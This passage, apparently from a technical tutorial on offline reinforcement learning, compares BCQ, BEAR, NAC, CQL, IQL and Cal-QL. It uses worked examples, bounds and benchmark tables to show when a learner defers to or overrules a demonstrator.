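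With its standard settings, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the demonstrator on all four kinds of dataset in the main experiments, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behavioural cloning beat BCQ only on the expert data, where there was little reason to overrule the demonstrator.

### BEAR: the same actions in different proportions

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ defers too much because it keeps the learner's action frequencies close to the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator acted almost at random, the learner would too, even when the data were good enough to learn from. BEAR instead aims to constrain only the support, so the learner may take any action that the demonstrator took with at least a minimum probability ε, and may take it at any frequency.

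Suppose a demonstrator took action A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time and C never. With ε at 5%, the learner can't take C, but it can still usefully overrule the demonstrator by switching entirely to B if the critic rates B higher.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. In words, it is

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × coverage × new error + 1/(1 − γ) × lost optimality

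The coverage term measures how far the allowed policies can take the learner from the states in the data. It has a minimum of 1 when the learner can only repeat the policy that produced the data, and it rises as the learner gets more freedom. The new error is the largest average error in each state under any allowed policy, averaged over the states in the data. Lost optimality is the most that the restriction can lower a target when the critic's values are exactly right, and it falls as the learner gets more freedom.

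For the lifting arm's discount factor of 0.98, the bound becomes

loss ≤ 2,450 × coverage × new error + 50 × lost optimality

If the new error is 0.01, raising the coverage term from 1 to 2 adds 24.5 to the bound. The extra freedom improves the bound only if it reduces lost optimality by more than 0.49. (The proof in the appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the first term, which would double this threshold.)

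The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to use for setting ε. The arm's values all lie between −50 and 0, so its loss can never exceed 50. A second theorem bounds the coverage term for a given ε, but if ε is 10% and the rarest state the learner can reach makes up 1% of the data, that bound is more than 4,000 times the demonstrator's own coverage term.

### How BEAR checks for support

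The learner doesn't know the demonstrator's true probabilities, so BEAR can't apply ε directly. It fits a model to the recorded actions, draws a few actions from the model and a few from the actor, and measures how different the two sets are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

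Each similarity is an average over pairs of actions. BEAR trains the actor to raise the critics' estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

With only a few samples, MMD mostly detects whether the two policies' actions cover the same range. More samples would let it detect differences in how often the policies take each action, which BEAR is supposed to permit. Kumar and colleagues checked this in simulations and found that four or five samples gave slightly better learning results than ten. They leave open how to match supports reliably when actions have many dimensions. BEAR limits the average MMD over states, so the actor can stray far from the data in some states if it stays close in others.

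BEAR computes the critic's targets by drawing several actions from this constrained actor and taking the highest weighted value, much as BCQ does. At run time, it again draws several actions and executes the highest-rated one.

### BEAR against BCQ

On data from partly trained policies, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ and TD3 by large margins. BCQ's returns often stayed close to those of behavioural cloning, which suggests that it mostly imitated the recorded behaviour. On random data, BEAR beat the average recorded return while BCQ did poorly, and both did well on expert data. Replacing MMD with a constraint that compares probabilities generally gave worse results on data from partly trained policies, even after extensive tuning, although learning was faster on HalfCheetah.

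BCQ's poor results on random data are the clearest sign in these experiments that it wrongly defers to the demonstrator. TD3 often did well on the same data, so the data contained enough information to improve on the demonstrator.

These results seem to conflict with those of Fujimoto and colleagues, whose BCQ learner strongly outperformed a demonstrator that took a random action 30% of the time. But that demonstrator acted as an expert the rest of the time, so ten proposals would almost always include one close to the expert's action. A partly trained or random policy may take good actions much less often. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tested it.

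BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs, and Kumar and colleagues warn that methods like theirs can be too conservative when several policies produced the data.

### Lowering the ratings of untried actions

A learner can also leave every action available but lower the critic's estimates for actions it hasn't seen. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) did this with Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC) in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*. They observe that a critic trained only on good actions can learn that a state is good without learning that the demonstrated action makes it good, and may then raise its estimates for every action in that state.

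NAC changes the critic's weights in proportion to

[∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s)] × [target − Q(s, a)]

where ∇ indicates how an estimate responds to each weight. V(s) is a soft maximum, a smooth version of the highest estimate in the state:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions, and τ sets how smooth the maximum is.

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, this update includes a ∇V(s) term. If a weight raises the estimates of all actions in a state equally, it raises V(s) by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change. The update changes only the weights that distinguish the demonstrated action from the others. A companion update adjusts the overall level of V(s). Suppose three actions each have their own entry in a table, all starting at 0, with a target of 3, τ at 1 and a step size of 0.1. The first update raises the demonstrated action's estimate to 0.2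 and lowers the other two to −0.1.

If a demonstrated action turns out badly, the update reverses, lowering that action's value and raising those of the alternatives. NAC can therefore learn to avoid some of the demonstrator's mistakes. It outperformed DQfD, which always favours demonstrated actions, in the driving games where Gao and colleagues tested it. But when the demonstrated action did well, NAC lowers the values of better and worse alternatives alike, and it relies on later practice to find the better ones. The sum in V(s) also suits a short list of actions, like the seven or nine in those games, better than a gripper's continuous movements.

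### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a similar method for fixed data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic to minimise the average of

w × [log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × [Q(s, a) − target]²

The last term is the ordinary training error on recorded steps. The first term lowers the soft maximum of all the estimates in a state and raises the estimates of the recorded actions, with w setting the strength of both effects. If the critic rates a demonstrated action at 9 and an untried one at 17, the lowering applies almost entirely to the untried action because its estimate is by far the highest.

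A simpler version, which Kumar and colleagues use in their proofs, shows how much each rating changes. For a table, it gives

rating = target − w × (learner's share / demonstrator's share − 1)

where each share is how often that policy takes the action. If the learner takes an action half the time, its rating ends up 49w below the target if the demonstrator took it 1% of the time, but only 4w below if the demonstrator took it 10% of the time.

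This can stop the learner from using a good action that the demonstrator rarely took. Suppose again that the demonstrator took A 90% of the time and B 10%, and that the true value of A is 10 and of B is 13. Suppose also that the critic's targets are exactly right and w is 1. If the learner takes each action half the time, the formula rates A at 10.4 and B at 9. The learner therefore shifts back towards A until it takes B 37% of the time, when both ratings are 10.3.

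At that point the learner averages 11.1, which is better than the demonstrator's 10.3 but well short of the 13 it could get by always taking B. It would always take B if w were 0.3 or less, but a smaller w also gives less protection against overrated actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough w, CQL doesn't overestimate the value of the learner's policy. This holds on average over the policy's actions, so the critic can still overrate particular actions, as it does A in the example. They also prove that CQL widens the average gap between the ratings of recorded actions and the ratings of actions it pushes down. This lowers e_L relative to e_D, so a wrongful override requires a larger error. For simplicity, these proofs assume that every action has some probability in the data, so they don't strictly cover actions with no examples.

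### Results on mixed and human data

The table gives scores from the CQL paper on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The "random and expert" datasets mix recordings from both kinds of policy. In the last two rows, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen. The cloned data combine human demonstrations with runs of a policy trained to imitate them.

| Dataset | SAC | Behavioural cloning | BEAR | CQL |
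|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 0.8 | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 24.6 | 92.5 |
| Pen, human | 6.3 | 34.4 | −1.0 | 37.5 |
| Pen, cloned | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL's largest advantage came on the mixed data. Kumar and colleagues point out that methods like BEAR depend on an accurate model of the policy that generated the data, which is hard to build when the data come from several policies. On HalfCheetah, SAC, which has no constraint, scored more than twice as high as BEAR, so BEAR's constraint seems to have hurt performance there more than it helped.

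On the expert Hopper data, CQL and BEAR did about as well as behavioural cloning and avoided SAC's failure. But on the cloned pen data, behavioural cloning beat CQL by almost 18 points. The identity used earlier for returns implies that the CQL learner must have taken some actions that were worse than the cloned policy's. Lowering the ratings of untried actions therefore doesn't ensure that a learner will match behavioural cloning. These results are averages over only four runs.

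### Learning without asking about untried actions

The critic's estimate for an untried action can't enter a training target if the target never asks for it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the critics that Park and colleagues tested, uses the target

r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) comes from the estimates of recorded actions alone. IQL fits V by minimising the average over recorded actions of

|τ − 1[u < 0]| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

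The bracket equals 1 if V is above the action's estimate and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, V settles at the average estimate of the recorded actions. If τ is close to 1, estimates above V count for more than those below it, so V moves towards the estimate of the best recorded action.

In the example with A at 10 and B at 13, setting τ to 0.5 gives V = 10.3, the demonstrator's average. V rises to 11.5 when τ is 0.9 and to 12.75 when τ is 0.99. If the critic also rated a third, untried action at 17, none of these values would change.

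The learner still needs a policy, which IQL usually gets by copying recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic rates above V. If the weight is exp(Q − V), B gets about 20 times as much weight as A, so the learner takes B 69% of the time instead of 10%. The critic's estimates for untried actions don't affect this choice either.

This protection disappears if the actor follows the critic's gradient instead. But Park and colleagues usually got higher scores by following the gradient with a penalty for leaving the data, which suggests that strict copying can miss some improvement.

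IQL also keeps some maximization bias among the recorded actions. If the demonstrator took an action only a few times and it happened to turn out well, the critic can overestimate its value, and a high τ gives that overestimate more influence on V. The policy also gives no weight to actions missing from the recordings, however good they are, so the learner defers to the demonstrator by design.

### When low ratings cause new overrides

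Pessimism can prevent wrongful overrides, but it can also cause them if the learner trains on fixed data first and starts practising later. Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 10, but a conservative critic estimates its value at only 2. The learner then tries another action worth 5, and with practice the critic estimates that value correctly. The new action now looks better than the demonstrated one, although it is worth 5 less.

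In the earlier notation, e_L is 0 and e_D is −8. Their difference of 8 exceeds the gap of 5, so the override is wrongful. The critic rates the learner's action correctly, so the mistake comes entirely from underrating the demonstrated one.

CQL favours recorded actions within each state, but it can still rate them too low because its targets include pessimistic estimates for later states. With a discount factor of 0.98, an average reduction of 0.16 at every step adds up to 8 in a task that never ends.

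Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) modifies CQL to address this problem. Its designers found that policies trained with conservative methods could get worse when practice began, because the critic's ratings were far below the returns the policies earned. A mediocre action then looked like an improvement as soon as the learner tried it.

In the part of CQL's formula that lowers ratings, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with

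max[Q(s, a), V_ref(s)]

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the demonstrator's, which the learner can estimate from the recorded returns. Once a rating has fallen to V_ref(s), the pessimistic term stops pushing it down. If V_ref(s) is 10 and this keeps the demonstrated action's rating near 10, the action that earned 5 no longer looks better.

The floor offers less protection when the demonstrator is poor, because V_ref(s) is then low. It can also leave some untried actions rated about as highly as the demonstrator's average, so the learner may still try bad ones. This is risky if a single mistake can break the machine.

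### How strong the penalty should be

The right amount of deference depends on how many untried actions are better than the demonstrated one. The table below shows the effect of subtracting a fixed penalty from every untried action's rating in the earlier example, where each of 1,000 untried actions is better or worse than the demonstrated one by 1.

| Penalty | Correct and wrongful overrides if 10% are better | Average gain over copying | Correct and wrongful overrides if 50% are better | Average gain over copying |
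|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 and 278 | −0.21 | 346 and 154 | +0.19 |
| 2 | 31 and 60 | −0.03 | 154 and 33 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 7 and 6 | 0.00 | 33 and 3 | +0.03 |
| Block all untried actions | 0 and 0 | 0.00 | 0 and 0 | 0.00 |

With a good demonstrator, a penalty of 4 removes nearly all the wrongful overrides and loses little, because following the critic was a net loss anyway. The same penalty loses most of the possible gain when the demonstrator is mediocre, because it removes 313 correct overrides along with 151 wrongful ones. If the recordings contain no untried actions, we can't tell directly from them which half of the table applies.

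The Atari results in the CQL paper suggest that pessimism is most useful when data are scarce. With 1% of a DQN agent's training history, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two standard learners. With 10% of the history, its lead shrank (13,856 against 8,624), and a standard learner beat it in Seaquest and Asterix. However, CQL's score in Asterix fell from 592 to 156 with the larger dataset, which the amount of data alone can't explain.

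The quality of the demonstrations matters too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert recordings for two simulated robots and found that its performance fell as the random share rose. The decline is consistent with CQL keeping the learner too close to the random actions, but it could also have come partly from having fewer expert examples. The paper proposes limiting how far the policy may depart from the data, and the designer can loosen this limit to permit more overrides.

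A single penalty or limit treats good and bad untried actions alike. *Beyond Penalization* instead tries to separate beneficial untried actions from detrimental ones, so that the learner can suppress only the latter. On fixed data, however, the learner must predict which are which, because the data doesn't record outcomes for untried actions. If the prediction is wrong, the learner either takes a bad action or keeps copying a demonstrator it could have improved on.
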